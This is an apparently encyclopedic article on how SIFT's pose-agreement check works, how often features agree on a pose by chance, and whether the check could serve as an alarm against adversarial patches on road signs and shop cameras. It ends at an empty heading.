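# Pose agreement between image features as a check for spoofed evidence in machine perception

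## How SIFT accepts an object, and how the rule could serve as an alarm

Pose agreement is a test that some object recognition programs apply before they report an object. The program searches an image for small details recorded from earlier photographs of the object. From each detail it finds, it calculates a pose for the whole object, meaning its position, apparent size and orientation. The program accepts the object only if several details imply nearly the same pose.

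The best-known program of this kind is SIFT (Scale-Invariant Feature Transform). David Lowe, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, introduced it in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features* (1999) and described a revised version in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004). Lowe needed the pose-agreement test because many details in a busy photograph resemble stored features by chance, and chance matches rarely imply the same pose for an object.

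People can deliberately fool the cameras that help steer cars and run shop tills, for example with an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern made to change a vision system's output. A patch is one form of spoofed evidence, which is sensor data that an attacker has arranged so that the system reports something untrue. Most of the systems under attack recognise objects with neural networks, which learn their own cues from examples and don't necessarily check that an object's parts fit together. A pose agreement check running beside the network might raise an alarm if the parts are missing or wrongly arranged, but an attacker who knows about the check might supply the right parts in the right arrangement.

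### Features, descriptors and matches

A feature is a small distinctive region of an image, such as the corner of a printed letter. For each feature, SIFT records its position, scale (roughly, how large the region is), orientation, and descriptor, which is a list of numbers describing what the region looks like.

To find features, SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. In the resulting stack of difference images, it picks out every pixel that is brighter or darker than all 26 of its neighbours: eight in the same layer, nine in the layer above and nine in the layer below. The layer determines the feature's scale. SIFT then drops candidates that have low contrast or lie along a straight edge, because a little noise can shift those along the edge. In Lowe's example photograph, which is 233 by 189 pixels, these two tests cut 832 candidates to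 536. A typical image of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 features.

The orientation of a feature is the direction in which brightness changes most strongly around it. SIFT measures everything else relative to that direction and to the feature's scale, so a letter that is farther away, or on a tilted sign, still gives nearly the same descriptor. SIFT divides the region around the feature into a four-by-four grid and adds up how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It scales this vector to a fixed length to cancel changes in contrast, and caps each number at 0.2 of that length so that a single harsh highlight has less influence.

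To teach SIFT an object, a user photographs it and stores the features. For each feature in a new image, the program finds the stored feature whose descriptor is closest by Euclidean distance, and this pair is called a match. Every feature gets a match this way, even one on a leaf or a brick that has no true partner in the store. A fixed limit on distance does a poor job of removing these false matches, because some descriptors are much more distinctive than others.

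To filter out false matches, Lowe's program divides the distance to the closest stored feature by the distance to the closest one from a different object, and rejects the match if the ratio is above 0.8. A correct match is usually much closer than any alternative, while a false one tends to have several alternatives about equally near. Lowe tested this on a store of 40,000 features, using images that were rotated, rescaled, tilted 30 degrees in depth and given added noise. The 0.8 limit removed 90% of the false matches and fewer than 5% of the correct ones.

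If 1,900 of an image's 2,000 features had no true partner, about 190 false matches would still survive the ratio test. The test also doesn't remove correct matches to other known objects in the scene, which are just as unhelpful for deciding whether one particular object is there. Lowe reports that the useful matches for an object often make up less than 1% of the total.

### Voting on a pose

A single match already implies a complete pose, because each feature carries a position, a scale and an orientation both in the stored photograph and in the new image. Dividing the new scale by the stored scale gives the object's relative size, s. Subtracting the stored orientation from the new one gives its rotation, θ. If the stored feature sits at an offset d from the centre of the object, and the new feature sits at position p, then the centre of the object should lie at

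c = p − s · R(θ) · d

where R(θ) stands for a rotation by θ. The pose in (c, s, θ) is the match's vote.

Suppose the store holds a photograph of a stop sign 200 pixels wide, and a new street scene produces four matches to it. The numbers below are invented, and positions are measured in pixels from the top left corner of the image.

| Stored feature | Offset from the sign's centre | Position in new image | Relative size | Rotation | Implied centre |
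|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the S | 60 left | (410, 300) | 0.50 | 0° | (440, 300) |
| Bar of the T | 20 left, 20 up | (430, 289) | 0.55 | 0° | (441, 300) |
| Edge of the P | 70 right | (477, 301) | 0.50 | 0° | (442, 301) |
| Side of the O, matched to a leaf | 20 right | (150, 90) | 2.50 | 140° | (188, 58) |

Three of the matches imply an upright sign about 100 pixels wide, centred near (441, 300). The match on the leaf implies a huge, nearly upside-down sign elsewhere in the picture.

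SIFT collects the votes in a four-dimensional table, with two dimensions for location, one for scale and one for orientation. Each compartment of the table, called a bin, spans 30 degrees of orientation, a factor of two in scale, and a quarter of the object's projected size in location, which for the sign above is 25 pixels. Lowe made the bins this wide because four numbers only roughly describe how a solid object's appearance changes as the camera moves around it. Two nearly equal votes could still fall on opposite sides of a bin boundary, so each match votes for the two nearest bins in every dimension, for a total of 16 entries. SIFT treats any bin with at least three entries as a candidate object.

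The table is a version of the generalised Hough transform. In this method, each piece of evidence votes for every placement of a shape that would explain it, and the placements with the most votes become candidates. Hough (1962) patented the original method, which finds straight particle tracks in bubble-chamber photographs, in *Method and means for recognizing complex patterns*. Ballard (1981) extended it to arbitrary outlines in *Generalizing the Hough transform to detect arbitrary shapes*.

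Lowe chose voting over RANSAC, a common alternative that fits a transformation to small random samples of the matches and keeps the fit that the most matches support. He notes that RANSAC performs poorly when much less than half of the matches are good, and SIFT has to work when only one in a hundred is. With voting, three agreeing matches can be enough for SIFT to accept an object, however many others disagree. This helps a recogniser in a crowded scene but weakens the rule as an alarm, because someone forging evidence may need to make only three matches agree.

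### The affine fit and the final decision

A full bin is only a rough agreement. The next stage, geometric verification, fits one transformation to the whole group of matches and discards those that do not fit. SIFT uses an affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, resize and stretch a flat picture. It sends a point (x, y) in the stored photograph to a point (u, v) in the new image:

u = m₁x + m₂y + a

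v = m₃x + m₄y + b

The four m values handle rotation, size and stretch, and a and b handle the shift. Each match supplies two equations, and there are six unknowns, so the fit needs three matches. With exactly three, unless they lie in a line, the equations have an exact solution, and a wrong position cannot show up until a fourth match arrives, though a wrong scale or orientation still can. With more than three, the program writes all the equations as one system, Ap = q, where p holds the six unknowns, and takes the least-squares answer:

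p = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀq

This is the transformation that makes the sum of the squared distances between predicted and observed positions as small as possible.

SIFT then compares every match in the group with the fitted pose. Matches that agree within a set tolerance are inliers, and the rest are outliers. The tolerance is half that of the voting bins. In the earlier version, Lowe gave the limits: 15 degrees in orientation, a factor of √2 (about 1.41) in scale, and 0.2 of the object's size in location. SIFT removes the outliers, refits the pose to the remaining matches, and repeats the comparison. If fewer than three matches remain, it rejects the object. It also searches for matches that agree with the fitted pose but fell outside the original bin.

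After these checks, SIFT accepts the object only if the probability that it is present exceeds 0.98. It calculates this probability with a model from *Local Feature View Clustering for 3D Object Recognition* (Lowe, 2001), which accounts for how many matches would fit the pose by accident. Three matches may be enough for an object that covers a small part of the image, but a large object in a heavily textured scene may need as many as ten. Three agreeing features are therefore only the minimum, and a designer who borrows the rule for security has to decide whether to borrow the probability threshold too.

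### Insertion, hiding and alteration

Attacks on recognition systems differ in the errors they cause. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, tested three kinds of attack using printed patches in a mock-up of an unstaffed shop with cameras.

- An *insertion attack* makes the system report an absent object. The shop's camera counts a packet of crisps that is not on the shelf.
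- A *hiding attack* makes it miss a present one. A thief carries off an expensive item and the camera registers nothing.
- An *alteration attack* makes it mislabel or misplace a real object. The camera takes one brand for another, and the customer pays the wrong price.

This division is common, though the names vary. Na and colleagues, for example, call insertion "Creating". *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also describes attacks that make a detector's boxes disappear, appear where they should not, or carry the wrong label.

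Road signs are the other standard target, and attacks on them appear less dangerous to commercial products than laboratory figures suggest. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks on the sign readers of four commercial vehicle models, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect, which is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular vehicle.

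The same tests showed that once a commercial system detects a sign, it tends to keep it in memory until the car has passed. This matters for any alarm because a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the camera could have registered the sign, while an insertion attack has to succeed only once.

### Two ways to build an alarm

One design, called a *confirmation alarm* here, uses a program to check the neural detector's labels. For example, the detector draws a box in the image and labels it "stop sign". The checking program fetches the stored features of a stop sign, extracts the features inside the box, and runs Lowe's sequence of matching, voting and fitting. It accepts the label if enough matches agree on a pose and the sign's outline in that pose roughly fills the box. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

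The other design, a *conflict alarm*, does not need a neural network's output. It examines matches that Lowe's recogniser would discard, and fires when features that should belong to one object imply different poses for it. It cannot fire at every disagreement, because photographs normally produce some stray outliers. A workable version would fire only when two sizeable groups of matches, in the same place and to the same stored object, imply incompatible poses.

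Now take one stop sign through both.

In an insertion attack, there is no sign at the junction, and the attacker puts up a poster that the neural detector reads as one. Whether the confirmation alarm goes off depends on what the poster shows. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, a method for generating images that recognition systems classify as a stop sign but that contain elements such as pandas and look more like street art. Only 21% of the people surveyed saw a normal sign. The paper compares DiffSign with an attack that included the word STOP in its image, and 68% of people saw a stop sign in that one. SIFT finds few features in areas of flat colour, so most of what it stores about a stop sign will come from the lettering and the border. A poster without the lettering should therefore fail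 the confirmation check, while a poster with the four letters in their proper places should pass. These are predictions from how SIFT works, not measured results. They imply that the alarm can catch a poster that the network mistakes for a stop sign but that doesn't look like one, and that it will miss a good picture of a stop sign put up where there should be none.

The conflict alarm would not go off for the panda poster, because a picture with no stop-sign features produces no votes that could disagree. It might catch a collage, such as a poster crowded with S's, P's and sign corners at various sizes and angles. The car may store a false sign in memory after a single detection, so either alarm has to finish its check before that happens.

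In an alteration attack, a sticker on a real stop sign makes the network report a speed limit. The confirmation alarm looks for the features of a speed-limit sign, finds no group that agrees on a pose, and fires. This is probably its best case, since the attacker has changed the label without supplying evidence for the new one. The alarm can also catch some errors of size or position. If the network's box is twice as wide as the sign in the fitted pose, one of the two is wrong. The conflict alarm stays silent as long as the visible letters of STOP still agree on a pose and the sticker has no sign features of its own. It would fire if the sticker carried a second STOP, a third of the size and slanted at 45 degrees, because the two sets of letters would vote for different poses in the same spot.

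In a hiding attack, the sticker makes the network report nothing, so a confirmation alarm that checks only the network's claims has nothing to check. The remedy is to run the SIFT recogniser over the whole image and raise an alarm whenever it finds a sign that the network has missed. Lowe's method suits this task fairly well because he built it to find partly covered objects, and it can recognise an object from a few features when the object may have dozens. The conflict alarm again adds little, since the features on the uncovered part of the sign are consistent with one another.

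The confirmation alarm covers more of these cases, while the conflict alarm is useful mainly against evidence pieced together from real fragments. Both have practical trouble with road signs. Lowe listed conditions in which recognition struggled, including simple objects without much visual texture and objects that fill a very small part of the image, and a distant road sign fits both descriptions. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide, 50 metres ahead of a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, appears 18 pixels wide. At the density Lowe gives for a typical image, about one feature for every 125 pixels of area, the sign would yield roughly two features, which is below the minimum even before matching begins. At 25 metres it would yield eight or nine. A confirmation alarm that fired at every unconfirmed sign would therefore fire at most genuine signs in the distance, so it would have to wait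 until the car was closer.

If an alarm makes the car ignore a sign, an attacker can hide a real stop sign from the car by damaging the lettering just enough that SIFT fails to confirm it, even though the neural network still recognizes it.

The conflict alarm can go off falsely because of the sign's shape. An octagon has eight nearly identical corners, each turned 45 degrees from the next, and SIFT's descriptors are designed to ignore rotation. A corner in the image can easily match the wrong stored corner and then vote for a sign of the right size in the right place, but turned by 45 or 90 degrees. The ratio test does not remove such matches, because it compares the closest stored feature only with features of different objects. An untouched sign can therefore produce a group of votes that looks like tampering, so a designer would have to leave the corners out or allow for the symmetry.

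Lowe's tolerances are also loose for this purpose. On a sign 100 pixels wide, the 1999 limits allow a letter to be up to 20 pixels out of place, turn by up to 15 degrees, or grow by up to 41%, and still count as an inlier. Lowe set them for solid objects seen from changing angles, where an affine transformation is only an approximation. The approximation is good for a flat sign at a distance, so a designer could tighten the limits considerably, but the system would then reject more blurred or bent signs.

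Neither alarm is an independent channel, meaning a source of evidence that an attacker must compromise separately. SIFT and the neural network use the same camera image, so one printed sheet can carry both a pattern that misleads the network and correctly spaced letters that pass the check. A serious test of either alarm must include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

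## Probability theory: how often random features agree

False matches sometimes agree on a pose by accident. The chance is tiny for any particular three matches, but a photograph with 2,000 features contains more than a billion groups of three. Between 1988 and 2001, several computer vision researchers calculated how often such accidents happen, mainly to decide how many agreeing matches a recogniser should require. Their results describe the easiest conditions for a pose agreement check, where nobody has arranged the scene and every false match comes from clutter, meaning image features that don't belong to the object.

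### Lowe's probability model

In 2001, Lowe extended SIFT to combine photographs of an object taken from several angles. The combined record was less exact, so the program had to accept features up to 20% of the object's size away from their expected positions. With limits that loose, false matches form a plausible arrangement more often, and Lowe concluded that counting matches was no longer enough to decide whether the object was present.

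His replacement starts from one image feature that has nothing to do with the object. The chance that it matches the object anyway and also fits the proposed pose is

p = d · l · r · s

- d is the chance that the closest stored feature belongs to this object. Lowe sets it equal to the object's share of all the features in the store.
- l is the chance of a suitable location. The feature has to land in a window spanning 20% of the object's size in each direction, so l = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
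- r is the chance of a suitable orientation. The allowed range is 30 degrees, so r = 30/360, or about 0.083.
- s is the chance of a suitable scale. SIFT measures scale only roughly and finds most features at the finest scales, so this condition excludes about half of the false matches, and s = 0.5.

The last three factors multiply to 1/600, so one random match in 600 passes on geometry alone. The factor d lowers that rate further.

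The next number is n, the count of image features inside the outline that the object would have in the proposed pose. Lowe found this count much more accurate than an average density for the image, since a large outline or a heavily textured region offers more chances for accidents. If each of the n features fits by accident with probability p, the chance that at least k of them fit is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

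P(f | not m) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

Here m means that the object is present in that pose, f is the set of agreeing matches, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j features from n.

This is the probability of the evidence if the object is absent. A recogniser needs the probability that the object is present given the evidence, and Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. Lowe simplifies the theorem in two places. If the object is there, at least k matches will almost always appear, so he sets P(f | m) to 1. Any particular pose is improbable before the evidence comes in, so he also sets P(not m) to 1. That leaves

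P(m | f) ≈ P(m) / (P(m) + P(f | not m))

P(m), the prior probability of the object in that pose, is hard to estimate because it depends on how wide a range of poses is included. Lowe avoids this by using a single match to propose the pose. P(m) is then the probability that one match is correct, which was about 0.01 in his cluttered images. But the match used to propose the pose fits it automatically and can't count as evidence for it, so k falls by one, and three agreeing matches count as only two.

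In 2001, Lowe accepted an object if this probability exceeded 0.95, and reported that as few as four matches could be enough. He let the cut-off vary by application, depending on whether false alarms or misses would do more harm.

### A worked example

If the store holds 32 photographs with equal numbers of features, then d = 1/32 and p = 1/19,200. A match passes SIFT's later threshold of 0.98 only if the probability of accidental agreement is below about 0.0002. The table gives this reference's own calculations from Lowe's formula.

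| Features inside the outline (n) | Agreeing matches | Chance of the confirmations by accident | Probability that the object is present | Accepted at 0.98? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.00005 | 0.995 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.0051 | 0.66 | No |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.00017 | 0.983 | Yes |

By the same calculation, three matches are enough for an outline containing up to about 390 features, and four are enough for up to about 2,100, so one extra match allows for about five times as many features.

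A confirmation alarm can lose much of this protection. If its store holds only a stop sign, d = 1 and p rises to 1/600. A distant sign whose outline contains nine features could still pass with three matches, at a probability of 0.990. A closer sign with 200 features would need six matches, and one with 2,000 would need thirteen. A designer could lower d again by storing pictures of other objects as decoys, because many false matches would then go to the decoys.

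The 2001 model does not account for the ratio test. If that test removed 90% of the false matches here, as it did in Lowe's later experiment, p would fall tenfold, and an outline with 2,000 features would be about as safe as one with 200. This may be why the later version can often accept three matches.

The prior of 0.01 comes from images that contained known objects. In such an image, about 20 of 2,000 matches are correct, and each proposes a true pose. If each outline contains 200 features, false matches with two accidental confirmations add about 0.11 accepted proposals on average. Roughly 99.5% of accepted proposals are therefore true, as the table's first row shows. An image of a street with no known object in view would still produce about 0.11 accepted proposals on average, all of them false.

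Each accidental trio accounts for up to three of those proposals, so the rate is roughly one false object in 28 images. A ratio test that removed 90% of the matches would cut the number of trios a thousandfold, to one in 28,000 images, but a camera taking 30 images a second produces that many in about 16 minutes. A threshold suited to sorting photographs may therefore be too lenient for a camera that runs continuously. These figures are again this reference's own estimates, and real errors would tend to come in runs because successive video frames look alike.

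### How much of an object must match

In earlier work that needed no prior, Grimson and Huttenlocher (1988) analysed the kind of voting table that SIFT later used. Their paper, *On the Sensitivity of the Hough Transform for Object Recognition*, gives limits on how often false peaks appear, given measurement noise, partly hidden objects and bin size. They warned that careless use of the method on complex scenes is risky because the probability of false positives "can be very high".

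Grimson and Huttenlocher (1989), in *On the Verification of Hypothesized Matches in Model-Based Recognition*, derived a threshold for the fraction of an object's features that must match before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Take an object with m stored features and an image with s features (s now counts features and has nothing to do with scale). Any of the m · s possible pairings, right or wrong, is compatible with a small range of poses, since nobody can measure a feature's position and orientation exactly. Picture all possible poses as points in a space, with two axes for location and one for rotation. Each pairing then fills a small region of the space. If c is the average share of the space that one region fills, then

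λ = m · s · c

is the average number of pairings that fit a pose picked at random.

The pairings will not spread out evenly, and some poses will collect several by luck. To estimate how often, Grimson and Huttenlocher borrowed a formula from statistical physics, the Bose–Einstein distribution, which puts the chance that exactly k pairings fit a given pose at λᵏ/(1 + λ)ᵏ⁺¹. They considered the more familiar Poisson formula too, but chose this one because it predicts large pile-ups more often and so errs on the side of caution. Adding up the terms from q upwards gives a simple result:

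P(at least q pairings) = (λ / (1 + λ))^q

Now let f₀ be the fraction of the object's features that must match, so that q = m · f₀, and let δ be the highest acceptable chance of an accident. Setting the expression to at most δ, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound:

f₀ ≥ log(1/δ) / (m · log(1 + 1/(m · s · c)))

More clutter or looser measurement increases λ, which shrinks the logarithm in the denominator and raises the required fraction. A smaller δ raises the fraction comparatively little, because the fraction depends on δ only through its logarithm.

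Grimson and Huttenlocher tested the bound on RAF, a recogniser that Grimson had built with Lozano-Pérez. Its features were straight edges. A typical object had 32 of them, a typical scene had 100, and about half of each edge was hidden, which gave c = 0.0002215. With δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.245, so a match would need at least eight of the 32 edges. Recalculating the bound for this reference gave the same value.

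RAF often reported a few false objects when its threshold was 0.25 and none when it was 0.4. The errors at 0.25 are consistent with the bound, because δ applies to a single pose and RAF searches many. When Grimson and Huttenlocher chose δ to expect no accidental match anywhere in the space of poses, the bound rose to 0.319, between the two thresholds.

HYPER, a recogniser by Ayache and Faugeras, used a threshold of 0.25 and produced no false positives in a series of experiments. For half-hidden edges, the formula predicted thresholds between 0.23 and 0.32 for two of HYPER's objects, depending on the assumed error in orientation. The correct matches covered 55% and 40% of those objects, above the predicted thresholds. This is weaker support than the RAF comparison, because Grimson and Huttenlocher had to estimate many of HYPER's parameters from published illustrations. Still, the formula was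 not adjusted to fit the results, and its predictions came close to thresholds that two groups had found by trial and error.

### When clutter defeats the threshold

The bound can exceed 1, which would require a recogniser to match more features than the object has. Grimson and Huttenlocher point out that no number of matches can then keep the chance of an accidental match down to δ. With the RAF values, the bound reaches 1 at about 586 image features, according to a recalculation for this reference. With more image features than that, even matching all 32 of the object's features would not satisfy the formula.

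The exact location of this limit depends a good deal on how conservative the formula is. The formula uses a distribution with a long tail, and it counts pairings, so one stored edge can count several times if several image edges lie near its predicted place. Grimson, Huttenlocher and Jacobs counted differently when they studied a related method in *A Study of Affine Matching With Bounded Sensor Error*. They calculated the chance that a stored feature has at least one accidental partner, then applied the binomial distribution to the stored features, so that each counts once. The table applies both methods to the RAF values, with δ = 0.001. Its figures were calculated for this report.

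| Features in the image | Matches needed, 1989 formula | Matches needed if each stored feature counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| 200 | 13 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| 400 | 23 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| 600 | More than 32 | 12 of 32 |
| 1,000 | More than 32 | 15 of 32 |

Under the second method, the limit rises to about 7,400 features. Enough clutter does make agreement uninformative, but 586 is the point beyond which one conservative guarantee no longer holds, and it is a poor estimate of where recognition would fail.

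An attacker can exploit this by adding texture to the scene, without knowing the stored features. If the recogniser always accepts three agreeing matches, the added texture will make it report objects that aren't there. If it raises its threshold as clutter grows, it will start to miss real objects. For example, a stop sign that shows only eight or nine features at 25 metres will be missed if the threshold is ten matches, however clean the sign is. Like radio jamming, this doesn't let the attacker control what the system reports, but it forces the designer to accept either more false alarms or more misses.

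The location of the texture also matters under Lowe's model, which counts only the features inside the proposed outline, whereas the 1989 formula counts every feature in the image. Under Lowe's model, a wall of posters beside a sign does not raise the number of matches needed to confirm the sign, though it creates more places where a false sign could appear. To raise that number, the attacker would have to put texture on the real sign or right against it.

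Clutter in real images is patchy even without an attacker. Sarachik (1994), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Gaussian Error in Object Recognition*, tested a recogniser that proposes a pose from three matched points and scores the other features by how close they lie to their predicted positions. Sarachik assumed that clutter was spread evenly over the image and set a threshold that should have let through 1% of false poses. In photographs of a telephone, an army knife and a fork, it let through 39%, 47% and 46%.

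To find the cause, Sarachik scattered the same number of clutter points evenly across the telephone image, and the prediction then matched the results. In the original image, the points were bunched together. A pose proposed from three randomly chosen points was likely to start in a dense area, and its predicted features fell in the same area, where they easily matched other points. Sarachik then estimated the density around each proposed pose and set a separate threshold for it. This cut the false alarm rates to 2.1%, 2.8% and 4.3%, still above the 1% target. The experiment covered only three objects, but the errors were large enough to rule out using a single threshold for a whole image.

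### The effect of tighter geometry

The other way to reduce accidents is to make agreement harder to achieve. How much this helps depends on the precision of the measurements, as Grimson and colleagues showed for affine transformations, the kind that SIFT fits. Any errors in the positions of the three matches that fix the transformation carry over into the predicted position of every other feature. If each position may be wrong by up to ε pixels, the prediction for a fourth feature may miss the measured position by as much as

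2ε · (1 + |α| + |β|)

where α and β describe the fourth feature's place relative to the first three. If neither exceeds 1 in size, the miss can reach 6ε, so an error of three pixels in the measurements can become 18 pixels in the prediction.

The recogniser has to search an area of that size, which grows with the square of the error. For an image 500 pixels wide, Grimson and colleagues calculated that a random feature would fall within the allowed area with probability 0.00012 at ε = 1, 0.0011 at ε = 3 and 0.0029 at ε = 5. Their simulations gave similar values. A fivefold increase in measurement error made accidental agreement about 25 times as likely. They concluded that methods of this type produce false positives "with even moderate levels of sensor error".

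Repeated attempts raise the chance of accidental agreement. Suppose an object has 25 features, an image has 100, and errors are up to three pixels. By this reference's calculation from their formulas, a single choice of three starting matches has about one chance in 64,000 of accidentally matching ten or more of the other 22 features. There are 2,300 ways to choose three of the object's features. If the recogniser tries them all against the same three image features, the chance that at least one succeeds by accident rises to about 3.5%.

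*Enforcing 3D Constraints To Improve Object and Scene Recognition* (Hewitt, Goncalves and Munich, 2007) replaces the affine fit in Lowe's method with a homography, a transformation that also handles perspective, such as the far edge of a tilted sign looking shorter than the near edge. The program accepts the object if the homography accounts for most of the object's stored features. If it accounts for only some of them, the program searches other bins of the voting table for a second homography, which might describe a different surface of the same object.

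A second homography provides evidence beyond its additional matches, because both homographies must result from the same camera movement between the stored photograph and the new image, and each limits what that movement could have been. The program calculates how much these limits conflict, and this measure does not depend on how many matches support either homography. Hewitt and colleagues had first tried a weaker test, which requires only that each feature lie somewhere along a predicted line, but they found that many accidental matches could pass it in cluttered images.

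The extended method outperformed Lowe's original on three sets of images, at settings where neither produced any false positives. On 454 views from a robot's camera as it drove through a house, the extended method recognised 52% of the familiar places, against 19% for the original. On 80 difficult photographs of three toy figures, it found 63% of the objects present, against 30%. On 136 photographs of packaged products, it identified 97% of the products, against 89%. The original method was still the better choice when missing an object was much worse than a false report, because a stricter test also rejects some real objects.

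The gains are large for solid objects, but less of the method applies to road signs. A flat sign has only one surface, so few features are left for a second homography to fit, and the program would accept or reject the sign mostly on the first. A flat photograph of a solid object could pass in the same way, since a single homography would explain nearly all of its features.

### The assumption of independence

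All of these calculations treat image features as independent, meaning that one accidental match does not make another more likely. Grimson and Huttenlocher state this assumption explicitly in their 1989 derivation. The study of affine matching uses it to multiply probabilities, and Lowe's binomial formula is valid only if each of his n features fits or fails independently of the others.

Ordinary images violate the independence assumption to some degree. Lowe notes that SIFT features overlap. If a shop's logo contains a letter like one on a stop sign, several features can cover that letter. They may all match the sign and agree on a pose because they record nearly the same pixels. In the first row of the worked example, two independent confirmations put the probability that the object was present at 0.995. If the second confirmation always accompanied the first, a single coincidence could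 produce both, and the probability would drop to about 0.49.

Real objects in the scene can have a similar effect. Sarachik noticed that false poses often scored well when they lined an object up along its own axis of symmetry. When all three starting points came from the object but were paired incorrectly, the false alarm rate rose from 2.8% to 6% for the knife and from 2.1% to 3.4% for the telephone, but stayed at 4.3% for the fork. Sarachik suspected that symmetry caused the increase but could not confirm it, because the fork was highly symmetric and the knife was not.

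In these cases the dependence is accidental, and a designer can measure it on ordinary photographs and raise the threshold to compensate. But an attacker who prints a sign's letters in their proper places deliberately makes the matches depend on one another, and the formulas then don't predict how often the check will fail.

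## Worst-case theory: what agreement proves when an attacker chooses the features

A designer needs a different kind of result when an attacker can make features agree every time. Worst-case theory lets the attacker choose any false evidence and limits only the amount.

### Why three matches always fit

Three matches give six equations for the six unknowns of an affine fit, so a wrong position can't be detected from the fit error. For example, if the stored points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the image points are any P, Q and R, a shift by P moves the first stored point to P, and the four m values can then be chosen to move the other two to Q and R. The error is zero even if R lies on an unrelated object, such as a lamp post.

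The same is true of any three stored points that don't lie on a line, so rejection depends on the coarse voting bins and on each feature's own scale and orientation.

In general, k matches leave 2k − 6 spare equations, so three matches leave none, four leave two and ten leave fourteen. Lowe's 2001 version of SIFT has slightly more redundancy because it fits a similarity transformation, which can shift, rotate and resize a picture but not stretch it. This transformation has four unknowns, so three matches leave two spare equations and can produce a measurable error. However, a flat sign seen at an angle also produces an error, because its tilt makes it look narrower.

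Extra equations protect against accidental matches, since a random fourth feature is unlikely to fall in the right place, but an attacker can satisfy them all by choosing the pose first. The attacker picks one transformation, applies it to the stored points, and puts a suitable feature at each resulting position. Any number of features will then fit equally well, and their scales and orientations will also be right, because the same transformation determines them.

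### A planted group in Lowe's formula

Lowe's formula assumes that accidental agreements between features are independent of one another. For ten agreeing features in an outline that contains 200, with 32 stored photographs, it gives a probability below 10⁻²³ that the agreement is accidental. The program would therefore assign a probability of almost 1 to the object being present, even if one person had printed all ten features.

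The following calculation, made for this reference, adds a planted group to the formula. Suppose that a fraction q of the wrong starting matches, the ones that propose a pose, belongs to a planted group. Whenever the program starts from one of these, the rest of the group confirms the pose. The probability of finding k agreeing features with no object present is then at least q, for any k up to the size of the group. The probability that the object is present can be no higher than

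P(m) / (P(m) + q)

For this to reach 0.98, q must be at most P(m) × 0.02/0.98, or P(m)/49. With Lowe's value of 0.01 for P(m), the limit is 1/4,900. If more than about one in 4,900 wrong starting matches belongs to a planted group, the true probability stays below 0.98, however many features agree.

A threshold of 0.98 requires genuine starting matches to outnumber planted ones by about 49 to 1. Lowe's earlier threshold of 0.95 requires about 19 to 1. Suppose an image has 2,000 matches, of which 20 are correct, and an attacker plants a consistent group of 20 more. The probability for either group is then about one half, since nothing in the matches favours one over the other. To keep the average above 0.98, such groups could appear in no more than about one in 50 of these images.

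Lowe's program does not include q, so it would still report near certainty. A designer could add q to the formula but would struggle to estimate it, because past photographs don't show how often someone will attack in future. Raising k, the number of matches required, doesn't change q until k exceeds the number of features the attacker can plant.

### What a majority can guarantee

A designer can assume a limit on how many measurements are false instead of estimating how often attacks occur. Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, worked out what such limits guarantee when a robot calculates a pose. An estimation contract is a set of conditions on the measurements under which a particular method must return nearly the right answer, whatever the false measurements are.

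One of these contracts applies to maximum consensus, a method that returns the pose that fits the most measurements to within a set tolerance. Let n be the number of measurements and d the smallest number that can fix a pose, which is three for an affine fit. The contract has two conditions:

- At least (n + d)/2 of the measurements are genuine.
- Every set of d genuine measurements fixes a single pose. For an affine fit, this means that no three of the genuine points lie in a line.

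With 11 matches, at least seven must be genuine, which leaves the attacker at most four. The true pose fits all seven genuine matches, so the winning pose must fit seven or more. Any two groups of seven out of 11 have at least three members in common. The winning pose therefore fits at least three genuine matches, which are enough to determine it. If the measurements contain no noise, the winning pose is the true pose.

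With noise, the error is at most

2c√j / σ

where c is the tolerance and j is the number of shared genuine matches used in the calculation. The number σ measures how firmly the least favourable group of j matches fixes the pose. It is close to zero when their points nearly lie in a line, and the bound is then too large to be useful.

Carlone gives an example of fitting a plane to 15 points, nine of them genuine. Nine is enough to satisfy the first condition, since (15 + 3)/2 = 9. But four of the genuine points lie on the line where the true plane crosses a false one. The false plane fits both those four and the six planted points, so it is chosen with ten points to the true plane's nine.

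Road signs are open to the same trick. Features halfway up the letters of STOP lie nearly in a row. If an attacker plants features that imply a sign stretched vertically about that row, the genuine features in the row fit the false pose too.

Lowe's SIFT system doesn't meet the contract, because it accepts any large enough group of agreeing matches and often works when fewer than 1% of the matches are useful. A confirmation alarm could come closer if it counted only the matches to one stored sign inside the neural network's box, and accepted the sign only when well over half of them agreed on a pose. An attacker could then block recognition by adding enough false matches inside the box, but couldn't shift the reported pose while the contract's conditions held.

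The guarantees are much weaker than typical performance. Carlone tested a related method on sets of 50 measurements of a rotation. With random errors, the estimates were wrong by less than one degree at every error rate tested. Yet the error bound that a user could calculate in practice was larger than the greatest possible difference between two rotations. Another theorem covered a faster approximation, but it applied only when fewer than about 0.5% of the measurements were false, even at the most computationally demanding setting that Carlone examined. The low errors in the tests are weak evidence of security against an attacker, since random errors rarely agree with one another and an attacker can choose errors that do.

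### When half the evidence is false

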